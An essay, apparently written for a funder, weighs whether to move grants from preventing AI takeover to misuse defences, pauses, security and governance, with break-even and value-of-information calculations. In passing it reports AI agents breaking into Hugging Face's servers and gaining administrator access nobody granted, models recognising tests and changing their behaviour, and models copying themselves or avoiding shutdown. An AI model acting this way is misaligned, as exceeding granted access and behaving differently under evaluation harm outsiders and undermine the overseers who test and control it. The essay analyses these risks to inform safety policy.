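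That loss occurs only if the premise holds. Given the evidence so far, the chance of that over two years is only about 24 percent, so the expected loss is about 18 percent, which is little reason to abandon the measure. The premise is doubtful mainly because the missing capability may arrive soon, and slower development would delay it. A funder that moves money to other risks is betting that the capability will stay absent, so it has its own reason to support a slowdown.

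### The case for slowing down anyway

Christiano, who warned in November of a high risk of takeover within three years, devoted the third of his Hinton Lectures to how people should respond. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they would need to stop later. If a company holds back a very powerful model because it seems unsafe, but the company's security is weak, a rival may steal the model or the methods behind it, and waiting then has serious downsides. Christiano says there is a good chance of such a leak or theft (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

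This argument depends on the premise less than most arguments for a pause, because criminals and hostile states could also use a stolen model. The same is true of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. They ask for the ability to slow down, which would be useful against several risks, rather than an immediate slowdown. Some of those tools will be difficult to build. Barak notes that a company might disguise training as ordinary use of a model, and that inspections intrusive enough to prevent this could concentrate power.

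Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a pause but wants slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He thinks an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk. The attack on Hugging Face helped change his mind. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A botnet grows through many small break-ins, and agents can retry each one, so this fear doesn't depend on the capability that current models lack.

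On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

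The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, used its model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly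 worse.

Suppose an extra year of safety work would cut the chance of some catastrophe from 10 percent to 8 percent. If the benefit is proportional to time, a delay of 126 days would cut it by about 0.7 percentage points, and a delay of two and a half days by about 0.01. These estimates count only the benefit of postponement. If Anthropic's staff fix a serious weakness during the six weeks, the delay could reduce the risk by far more than 0.01 points.

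Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether that happens. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic's documents are the only source for both the original and the new starting date, and that the company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. In its October share prospectus, Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, listing it among the risks to investors.

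The AI Futures Project would go much further and delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. A plan that runs to 2040 loses little value if models lack foresight for another two or four years, because it mainly concerns later systems.

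Competition with China is a common objection to all these proposals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Limits on computing power would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. The estimate weakens the objection most for delays of a few months and is much less informative about a ten-year pause.

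### Defences against misuse

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and refuse or report a suspicious order. This screening happens when someone tries to obtain physical material, so it works whether the buyer learned from a textbook or from a model. Barak wants more of it, along with earlier detection of new viruses, faster vaccines and better protective equipment, which would also help in a natural pandemic. But a buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so persuading or requiring the remaining suppliers to take part may achieve more than improving the checks at those that already do.

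Finding a software flaw protects nobody until a programmer writes a repair and the owner of each affected machine installs it. AI has made finding flaws much cheaper, so the funder's money is now needed more for writing and installing repairs. Barak also points to an incentive problem, since a flaw costs its developer nothing until someone exploits it, and even then other people often bear the cost. Grants could pay the volunteers who maintain widely used free software, or help small hospitals and town halls install repairs.

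Liability addresses the incentive problem directly by making whoever builds or deploys an agent pay for the harm it does. For example, a haulage firm that would have to pay if its agent broke into a rival's booking system to find a free loading bay has a reason to restrict the agent's access and record its actions. But courts may struggle to establish which of several agents caused a loss, and the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful products. Liability is weakest against catastrophes, because no company can pay more than it owns. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat if insurers inspected safeguards before setting their prices.

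### Limits on delegation and on agents' resources

Competition pushes companies and governments to hand one decision after another to AI systems, so each step needs to be reversible. A law could require the operator of a power grid to run it without its AI system for one day every three months. The operator would then have to keep engineers who know how to do so. Financial regulators did something comparable after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. They introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

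In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against rules that classify decisions only as fully automated or not. If the law places the same burden on every system that doesn't involve a human in each decision, companies have little reason to develop better forms of oversight. The opposite mistake is to accept a human signature as proof of control, since an official who approves 400 recommendations a day is probably not checking them. Testing whether people can still do the job avoids both problems.

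Rules on accounts and assets would make it harder for agents to accumulate resources unnoticed. Banks, telephone companies and firms that rent out servers could link each agent's account to a responsible person or company, cap its spending, and freeze it when something goes wrong. As Claude Mythos 5's search for an email account showed, such checks can slow an agent down, but it may need only one lax provider to get round them. They also do little about an agent that uses its owner's accounts with permission. For that case, the law could require that whatever an agent earns remains the property of a human or a human-controlled company.

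These measures work too slowly to offer much protection against a three-week takeover, but that matters much less if current models can't carry one out.

### Checks on government

Barak thinks existing laws don't restrain governments well because legislators wrote them before AI could identify anonymous people, watch whole populations or make high-stakes decisions in bulk. He wants new limits on these uses and strong AI for the bodies that oversee governments. An AI monitor can read every document in a ministry, so officials can't hide wrongdoing by producing more documents than people can read. It can also read secrets that no outside human is allowed to see, because its operators can erase its memory afterwards.

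Barak would not rely on building AI systems that refuse to help with a power grab. A system inside a secret project has too little information about the outside world to work out what it is part of, and he doesn't want AI to decide for itself when to leak classified information. His alternative is a monitor, but a government that chooses the monitor's instructions can tell it to ignore the things that matter. The monitor therefore has to be accountable to a court, a legislature or some other body that the government doesn't control.

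Some people who work on catastrophic risks already give this problem a high priority. In an informal survey at the Existential Security Summit in February, 16 attendees ranked areas of work for a highly capable person who could be productive in any of them. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned power-seeking AI second, and biological risk fifth.

Sixteen people is a very small sample, and those who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't. They were also asked where one more capable person should go, not which risk is greatest. The survey's organiser guessed that AI safety receives 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled labour as work on concentrated power. Someone who believed that could think takeover is the larger danger and still send the next person to work on coups.

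### Reporting, evaluation and security

Incident reporting, outside evaluation and model weight security are worth having under almost any view of takeover, so the funder can pay for them before deciding whether to accept the premise.

A duty to report incidents lets other developers learn of a failure before they repeat it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the existing AI Incident Database relies on news coverage, so it includes only incidents that journalists found and published. A legal duty would capture more incidents, but only if developers notice them. OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack late, although some staff had seen early signs. A reporting rule should therefore cover early signs as well as confirmed damage, and protect employees who report them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees indications of very large majorities in the US Congress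 for incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Large majorities matter because overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House.

Outside evaluators can test a finished model, but Christiano pointed out in his third lecture that models can recognise tests and adjust their behaviour (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside companies with roughly the access of an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. They could examine training as it happens, check whether staff follow the company's own rules, and confirm whether a delay like Anthropic's took place. They are less useful if the company decides what they may see, as when OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigation to one week, so the law should guarantee their access.

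Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes five principles for legislation: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Lifland supports the evaluators, assessments and testing, though he wants far more restraint than Amodei does. A legislature that can't agree on the speed of AI development could still pass those three.

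Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and can train away its refusals. Good security against theft also makes it harder for a misbehaving model to copy itself to outside servers, and it makes a later pause practical, for the reason Christiano gives. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. If so, some of the safeguards the funder pays for work only on the developer's own copy.

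### Restricting access or spreading it

Barak describes a conflict in much of AI governance. Restricting access to powerful models makes misuse harder but leaves those models in the hands of governments and a few companies. Wider access makes it harder for any small group to dominate, but it also equips criminals. He concludes that restrictions should be narrow and address specific, measurable risks.

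The conflict is sharpest over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table shows how a government ban on releasing the most capable ones would affect each class of risk.

| Risk | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Lowers it | Fewer copies run where no developer can monitor them or switch them off |
| Gradual takeover | Unclear | There are fewer unmonitored agents, but society depends on fewer systems |
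| Active loss of control | Lowers it | A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but nobody can recall a downloaded one |
| Passive loss of control | May raise it | Users cannot inspect the model they depend on or keep a working copy |
| Biological misuse | Lowers it for a time | Novices lose a tutor until another source appears |
| Cyber misuse | Unclear | Attackers and defenders both lose a tool |
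| Seizing power with AI's help | Raises it | Critics and watchdogs have weaker AI than the people they watch |
| Structural risk | May raise it | Many products share one model, so one flaw affects them all |
| Resource accumulation | Lowers it slightly | Companies that host models can cut off agents that misbehave |

If sudden takeover needs capabilities that current models lack, the ban could raise total risk instead of lowering it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that if this premise is false, the ban lowers sudden-takeover risk by 0.20 percentage points and biological risk by 0.15 points but raises risk from concentrated power by 0.25 points. Total risk then falls by 0.10 points. If the premise is true and the ban lowers sudden-takeover risk by only 0.05 points, with the other effects unchanged, total risk rises by 0.05 points. The same reversal could happen with any measure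 that restricts access mainly to prevent sudden takeover.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a ban would work at all, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper, and malicious groups can ignore a licensing rule. They also compare reliance on a few models to the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when a single worm could infect computers everywhere. Their point about enforcement is strong over several years but weaker over several months, because a short delay may be all that vaccine developers or software maintainers need.

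A narrower rule would leave models open but require developers to filter dangerous biological material out of the training data. This would keep most of the protection against biological misuse, and the journalist would lose almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of removing abilities with both good and bad uses, since researchers developing defences need them too. A licensed biology laboratory could get those abilities from a separate model with access controls, which seems a better compromise than a general ban or no ban.

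Barak also imagines how a hurried restriction could make things worse. After a terrorist attack involving AI, the US government withdraws new models from general use and keeps them for national security and AI research. Rumours spread about what the secret models can do. China begins a secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first. This is only a scenario, but its first step is a familiar reaction to a frightening event. Governments would do better to agree on narrow rules before such an event.

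### The case for resilience

Resilience is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor centre their policy on it because experts disagree deeply about AI and will probably continue to. They would protect the free press and fair labour markets, bring more technical expertise into government, and build early-warning systems and defences against known threats. They think these policies would help whatever AI turns out to be. More cautiously, they would also promote open models and competition among developers, although they admit this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

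They reject the method this funder is using. Estimates of AI risk aren't based on a record of similar events or a precise model, so one expert's number can be a hundred times another's. They prefer policies that do good, or at least no harm, even if their main assumptions are wrong. This is a sensible test, and most of the measures that gain from the premise pass it. But the funder still has to divide its money between vaccines and monitoring AI agents, and any split implies some judgement about which danger is greater.

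People who expect takeover can reply that recovery requires people who can still direct it. Christiano describes takeover as a situation in which a president who wanted to stop the AI systems would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A society in that position can't learn from the experience and do better next time. Stronger networks might still make takeover less likely, but a policy focused mostly on recovery would fail if takeover happened.

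Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations don't give important jobs to untested systems. A system has to perform reliably in minor roles first, and one with dangerous habits would fail there. This argument is less convincing than when they wrote it, because models now recognise many tests and OpenAI's agents gained administrator access that nobody had granted them. Their better argument is that defenders have advantages, since they can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception.

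If sudden takeover needs capabilities that current models lack, resilience is the stronger policy for now, because society can survive and learn from most of the remaining harms. The main exception is gradual takeover, in which each harm looks recoverable on its own. A resilient society therefore also needs limits on delegation to AI, enforced before anything has gone badly wrong.

### The case for urgent harms first

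Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues more simply that policymakers and researchers have limited time and money and should devote most of their effort to more urgent harms, because threatening AI is not close. The commentary cites a survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It lists long-term planning and counterfactual reasoning among current models' weaknesses, which makes it an early version of the adviser's claim. It accepts that society will eventually need protection from much more capable systems, but concludes that there is plenty of time.

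That conclusion rested partly on the state of AI in July 2025, when Brookings saw no evidence that agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. By September 2026, Amodei was calling AI's growing ability to build its successors the main reason for much faster progress. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate of how much time remains is therefore out of date.

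The argument about limited resources doesn't depend on that estimate, but it is weakened by lead time, the time between funding work and having usable results. If safeguards take four years to develop and there is only one year's warning of the danger, safeguards started at the warning will arrive three years late. The best reply to Brookings is therefore to start early on the work that takes longest, which leaves room to spend more on present harms where results come quickly. Brookings also suggests that work on today's misaligned models may provide clues to later dangers, and research on training incentives is a good example.

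In November 2026, two writers in the Breakthrough Journal made a similar case that doesn't depend on AI progress being slow. They argued that fear of autonomous AI has diverted attention from the more obvious danger of people misusing it. They pointed out that every prominent incident involved models that developers were deliberately pushing to their limits, and that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. They compared such tests to flying a prototype aircraft hard to find where it breaks.

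The comparison to a test flight is partly fair, but the agents at OpenAI broke into another company's servers, and a well-run test flight would not harm outsiders. Developers also have to train and test each new model, so testing is itself a risk. The agents did use methods that human hackers have used for decades. This supports more spending on ordinary computer security, which protects against both hackers and agents.

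### What a European regulator could change

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows how a regulator could act on the premise without new legislation. Developers sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four systemic risks for their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. All four go through the same process of assessment and mitigation.

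A regulator that accepted the premise could choose which parts of developers' assessments to examine most closely, though it could not tell developers to ignore loss of control. Suppose four of its ten specialists work on loss of control. Two study whether models could plan and carry out a takeover, and two study whether developers can monitor their agents and shut them down. The regulator could move one of the takeover specialists to cyber offence, but it should keep the other, who would be the first to notice if models gained the missing capability. The two who study monitoring and shutdown should stay, because the code defines loss of control broadly enough to cover an agent that ignores its limits without planning a takeover.

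The code's list of four systemic risks leaves out the concentration of power and gradual disempowerment, but signatories must also look for risks beyond the list. The regulator could therefore ask how a developer would detect a hidden loyalty in a model, or whether a customer such as a tax office could keep working without the model. Because the regulator has so few staff, it would gain most from checks that address several risks at once. For example, an inspector who finds that a developer stores its weights carelessly reduces the risk that someone steals a model to carry out cyberattacks or to learn how to make biological weapons, and the risk that an AI agent escapes.

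## How confident to be before shifting effort

The grades given to research and governance work show how each agenda's value changes if the premise is true, but not how likely the premise has to be before the funder acts on it. That threshold depends on how bad it would be to move money out of takeover work that turns out to be needed, compared with leaving money there when it would have done more good elsewhere.

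### Break-even confidence

Consider the next dollar the funder would spend on takeover work, and count the value of that dollar in its best other use, such as preventing misuse, as 1. Let *k* be the dollar's value in takeover work if the premise is false. Its residual value, *r*, is the share of that value left if the premise is true, so the dollar is then worth *rk*. If the premise has probability *p*, the expected value of the dollar in takeover work is

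*k*(1 − *p*) + *rkp* = *k*[1 − *p*(1 − *r*)].

Moving the dollar does more good when this is below 1, that is, when

*p* > (1 − 1/*k*) / (1 − *r*).

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. The numerator is the share of its value that a dollar spent on takeover risk would have to lose to be worth no more than a dollar spent on the alternative. The denominator is the share it loses if the premise is true.

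Suppose *k* is 3 and *r* is 0.1. A dollar spent on takeover work would have to lose two thirds of its value to match the other use, and the premise, if true, would remove nine tenths. The funder should therefore move the dollar only if *p* is above two thirds divided by nine tenths, or about 0.74. If *k* is 10, the threshold is 1, so the funder would have no reason to move the dollar, because the two uses would be equally valuable even if the premise were certain.

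These inputs are illustrative, and an *r* of 0.1 favors the adviser, since even theory for superintelligent agents keeps about 30 percent of its value. The table shows how quickly the required confidence rises.

| Value of takeover dollar if premise false (*k*) | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 1 |
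| 3 | 0.74 | 0.95 | Never |
| 10 | 1 | Never | Never |

"Never" means that *rk* is above 1, so a dollar spent on preventing takeover does more good even if the premise is certainly true. In the hypothetical takeover-prevention grant at the outset, *k* was 8 and *r* was 0.25, so *rk* was 2.

At the other extreme, if a funder had already balanced its budget perfectly on the assumption that the premise was false, *k* would be 1 for the last dollar in each programme. Any *p* above zero would then justify moving some money out of takeover work, though perhaps very little, because *k* rises as that money leaves.

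The formula needs a correction if the alternative also loses value when the premise is true. Some misuse work does, because it guards against attackers who would need a model to invent something they couldn't test. If the alternative keeps a share *s* of its value, the funder should move the dollar only if

*p* > (*k* − 1) / [*k*(1 − *r*) − (1 − *s*)],

provided that the bottom of the fraction is positive. With *k* at 3, *r* at 0.1 and *s* at 0.8, the threshold rises from 0.74 to 0.80.

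Doctors make the same calculation when they decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill and no further test is available. For tuberculosis, *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) defines the threshold for treatment as the harm of treating a healthy patient, divided by that harm plus the benefit of treating a sick one. For the funder, moving the dollar corresponds to treating the patient. With *k* at 3 and *r* at 0.1, moving it loses 2 if the premise is false and gains 0.7 if the premise is true, so the threshold is 2/2.7, which is again 0.74.

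Most of the doctors said they would not treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20 to 50 percent, while the calculations put the threshold at about 2 to 3 percent. Regret may explain part of the gap, since clinicians seemed to give more weight to a death caused by needless treatment than to one caused by the disease. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, adding regret and cost to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8 to 11.9 percent.

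A programme director who would have to close a team may feel much the same about moving money. Under the formula, with *r* at 0.1, a director who wouldn't move a dollar even at 90 percent confidence is treating that dollar as more than five times as valuable in takeover work as elsewhere, and should be able to explain why.

### Building the probability from its parts

Suppose the funder assigns a probability of 0.8 to the premise's first claim, that the capability is needed, and 0.9 to the second, that current systems lack it. The third claim is that the capability stays absent. If it could arrive at any time, at a constant rate of 0.5 a year, the chance that it stays absent for *t* years is e^(−0.5*t*), or about 0.37 for two years. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a *p* of about 0.26.

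These inputs are also illustrative. The earlier reading of the evidence was less favourable to the first two claims and assumed a slower arrival, but gave a similar figure of 24 percent.

In this example, an adviser could be justifiably 90 percent sure that today's models lack the capability, even though the premise is only 26 percent likely. Complete certainty about the first two claims would raise *p* only to 0.37. If the funder's results must hold for four years, *p* falls to about 0.10. With the first two claims at 0.8 and 0.9, *p* could not exceed 0.72 even if the capability were certain never to arrive, which is still below the 0.74 needed to move a dollar when *k* is 3.

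Each probability must also assume that the earlier claims are true. The funder should ask how likely current models are to lack the capability *if* sudden takeover needs it, using the same capability for both claims. Current models almost certainly can't forecast a whole war, but a takeover may not require that. It may well require some ability to anticipate how a security team will respond, which models are more likely to have already. An adviser who thinks of the security team when judging what takeover needs, but of the war when judging what models lack, will get a *p* that is much too high.

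A constant arrival rate is a simplification, and uncertainty about the rate changes the estimate. Suppose the funder thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 a year. The average is still 0.5, but the chance of two more years without the capability rises from 0.37 to 0.49, because the slow case contributes so much. If two years pass without the capability, the funder should be about 83 percent confident that the rate is the slow one. The longer the capability fails to appear, the longer the funder should expect to wait for it, provided that people were looking for it in ways that would have found it.

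Other evidence can show that the rate is high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says forecasters should revise their assumptions about long timelines if, for example, AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. METR found that, when progress was easy to check, agents completed projects that take experts days or weeks, which comes close to the first sign. Neither sign measures foresight about opponents, but both developments would speed up the research that might produce it.

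### Whether a 1 percent chance is enough

Some people would reject this calculation because they think takeover would be so bad that even a 1 percent chance of it justifies continued work to prevent it. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, by the LessWrong user deep, describes this attitude. An AI safety researcher had told deep that alignment would very probably be solved by default, meaning without special effort. When the researcher said this to other people, they asked whether it was really more than 99 percent likely, and whether the remaining 1 percent wasn't worth spending a career on.

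Deep grants that "1% of huge is huge", but replies that people should notice when their top priority has become perhaps a hundred times less important. Both can be true, because a risk that has fallen a hundredfold can still be worth working on without being the best use of the next dollar.

The 1 percent argument is strongest when the alternative is something ordinary, such as funding a museum, and much weaker when the alternative is preventing another catastrophe. If an AI-assisted coup would be as bad as an AI takeover, the stakes cancel out, and the comparison depends on how likely each catastrophe is and how much a dollar reduces that likelihood. Relying on the stakes then requires arguing that takeover would be much worse than the other outcomes, for instance because people could recover from a dictatorship but not from a takeover. That view is reasonable, and the value of *k* should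 reflect it.

With *p* at 0.26 and *r* at 0.1, the expected value of a takeover grant falls by about 23 percent for this funder, far less than a hundredfold. That drop can change which of two similar grants ranks first, but it can't justify abandoning a field.

One commenter pointed out to deep that alignment by default is a minority opinion and that nobody really knows how hard alignment is. Deep agreed that a personal hunch of 99 percent shouldn't become a considered judgement, and suggested spreading bets across several possible futures. Deep also thought that futures with short timelines, a very fast takeoff and no alignment by default were "pretty doomed". If so, the likelihood of such a future would not be enough reason to spend money on it.

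Another commenter argued that once AI systems can do every job, people will have nothing to bargain with and will survive only if those systems value them for their own sake. This argument would raise the residual value of alignment research without relying on a tiny probability, because the research would matter even without a sudden takeover. Deep replied that the same loss of bargaining power is just as strong a reason to expect authoritarian rule and gradual disempowerment, where governance may help more than technical research.

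### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Philosophers have studied a much more extreme form of the 1 percent argument. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a donor with $2,000, who can pay either for bednets that are certain to save one life from malaria or for research that might one day allow infinitely many happy lives to exist. The chance that the donation makes this happen could be one in 10^100. Under expected value theory, which multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds up the results, the donor should fund the research.

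The problem arises even when all the goods at stake are finite. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any modest good and any probability above zero, some finite good is so large that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the modest good for certain. He accepts that this seems absurd but doesn't trust that reaction, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

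He also thinks that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse absurdities. It seems reasonable to accept a slightly smaller chance of success for a sufficiently larger prize. But someone who accepts a 1 percent cut in the probability each time will go from certainty to one chance in 10^100 in about 23,000 steps. To stop along the way, they must either refuse a trade that seems reasonable or deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

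Wilkinson also argues that refusing long shots, however good, can make you inconsistent. Suppose you would not prefer a long shot to a safe bet, taken on their own. Now add your uncertainty about how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley, which neither choice can affect. If that uncertainty is spread widely enough, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe bet to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some. It is then hard to deny that the long shot is better. Yet you also know that if you spent years studying the Indus Valley and settled the question, you would no longer prefer the long shot, whatever you had found. Fanatics avoid this inconsistency because they would take a good enough long shot either way.

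Critics reply that fanaticism has problems too. In a classic example, a game's prize doubles with every coin toss until the coin lands tails, so the expected prize is infinite although every actual prize is finite. A fanatic would rather play than take any prize the game could give, so they would give up whatever they had just won, and a little more, to play again. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some arguments for fanaticism damage only the less plausible moderate views, and that others are just as much of a problem for fanatics. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) takes a middle position, in which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks but rules out the most sweeping versions of both sides.

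Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, disputes a different step, the assumption that a dramatic claim deserves a probability as high as 1 percent. He is responding to the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, who remarked that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Thorstad answers that anyone can invent such claims, for example that a dictator named Carol will torture every living being for ages. Most claims like this must have minute probabilities because they contradict one another, so we need evidence before assigning one of them 1 percent. He adds that if a case depends on several doubtful claims, their probabilities must be multiplied, and enough multiplications make the expected stakes small even when the payoff is enormous.

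Yetter-Chappell replied that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default. He also noted that a house fire is unlikely but still worth insuring against. The comparison is partly fair, but homeowners have fire statistics, while a funder assessing AI takeover has to rely on arguments and indirect evidence. The funder should ask for these, including from the adviser, whose premise also depends on several doubtful claims all being true.

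Some philosophers would ignore risks below a certain probability. Thorstad lists thresholds of about 1 in 100,000 (Condorcet), 1 in a million (Borel) and 1 in 2 quadrillion (Bradley Monton). He also quotes Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, who suggest at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. If the effect is proportional to the money, a million-dollar grant has a 1 in 100 million chance of doing so, which is below Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds but above Monton's.

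But they would have to treat a million-dollar grant against engineered pandemics or coups the same way, since one such grant is also very unlikely to prevent the catastrophe. A rule for ignoring small probabilities therefore gives the funder no particular reason to move money from takeover to misuse. It also gives different answers for a single grant and for the whole field's spending, which might change the risk noticeably. Both kinds of grant have a small and broadly similar chance of preventing a catastrophe, so the funder can choose between them without settling whether fanaticism is true.

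### When a test is worth more than acting now

The funder could pay to improve its estimate before acting on it. Health economists put an upper limit on what such information is worth. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* describes this limit as the chance that a decision made on current evidence is wrong, combined with the cost of being wrong. No study can be worth more, because even perfect information can only prevent that mistake.

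Suppose the funder is deciding whether to move $20 million, with *p* at 0.26, *k* at 3 and *r* at 0.1. Since *p* is below the threshold of 0.74, it should leave the money where it is. If the premise is true, leaving it there wastes 70 cents of each dollar, or $14 million. The expected loss is 26 percent of that, about $3.6 million, which is what perfect information about the premise would be worth.

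Now suppose a team offers an imperfect study. If the premise is true, the study supports it 90 percent of the time, and if the premise is false, the study wrongly supports it 5 percent of the time. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The chance that the premise is true and the study supports it is 0.26 × 0.90, or 23.4 percent.
2. The chance that the premise is false and the study supports it anyway is 0.74 × 0.05, or 3.7 percent.
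3. After a supportive result, the probability of the premise is 23.4/27.1, or 86 percent. This is above 74 percent, so the funder moves the money.
4. Moving the money gains $14 million if the premise is true and loses $40 million if it is false. The study is therefore worth 0.234 × 14 − 0.037 × 40, or about $1.8 million.

The funder should buy the study if it costs $1 million. But if the study wrongly supported the premise 20 percent of the time, a supportive result would raise *p* only to 61 percent. The funder would then leave the money in place whatever the study found, so the study would be worth nothing.

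De Rooij and colleagues describe the same limits in medicine. A test is useful only if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor wouldn't treat even after a positive result, and above the upper one, the doctor would treat even after a negative result. For the better study in the example, the thresholds are about 14 and 96 percent, so a funder whose *p* is 5 percent should spend the million dollars on something else.

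A study's value depends on how long it takes as well as how accurate it is. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty, duration, and cost of chemical toxicity testing* counts a test's duration when valuing it, because people may go on making the wrong choice while they wait for the result. If the funder's study takes a year, and half of the $20 million has been spent by then, the study's value falls to about $0.9 million, which is less than it costs.

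A test of today's models could not do what this study does. Even proof that they lacked the capability would raise confidence in the second claim only from 0.9 to 1, and *p* from 0.26 to 0.29, which would not change the decision for a dollar with a *k* of 3. Such tests become valuable when the decision is close. With a *k* of 1.3 and an *r* of 0.1, the break-even confidence is just under 0.26, so the funder would narrowly decide to move the money. A test that found the capability in a current model would reverse that decision.

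When deciding whether to shift the more valuable takeover funding, the funder should look for information about how soon the capability will arrive. It could, for instance, pay researchers to test models of different ages on the same private planning problems and measure how fast scores improve. Slow progress over several generations would be better evidence about the next two years than the newest model's score.

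Forecasters can help choose the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses over the next century. Both camps considered evaluations of dangerous capabilities relevant, and one of the questions that mattered most was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. An answer in 2030 would come too late for grants that must produce results in two years, so the funder would need versions of the question with earlier deadlines.

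### What distorts the estimate

Suppose ten experts tell the funder that current models can't plan against opponents. If the funder starts at even odds and each opinion independently doubles them, the odds reach 1,024 to 1, or 99.9 percent. But if all ten are repeating what they read in the same METR report, their agreement counts for little more than one opinion, and the odds should only reach about 2 to 1, or 67 percent. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because AI safety is a small field in which people read the same evaluations and often work together. The funder would learn more by asking each expert what evidence they rely on than by asking another expert for an opinion.

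Experts also have reasons to prefer one answer. Deep is worried that the social circle around AI risk makes it harder for people to change their minds, because many of them care so much about the idea that safety is all that matters. Someone who has spent ten years working to prevent takeover may find the premise painful to accept. Others have reasons to accept it. A company that sells AI agents has a commercial interest in people believing that its agents can't plan a coup, and a biosecurity group would gain if grants moved away from takeover prevention.

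Experts with a stake in the answer can still be right, and excluding them all would leave the funder with few people who understand the models. The funder can instead ask them to estimate the three parts of *p* before anyone discusses which grants would lose money. It can also ask advisers what they predicted a year ago. An adviser who said in January that agents couldn't work unsupervised for days, and who hasn't changed any estimate since the summer, is probably not following the evidence.

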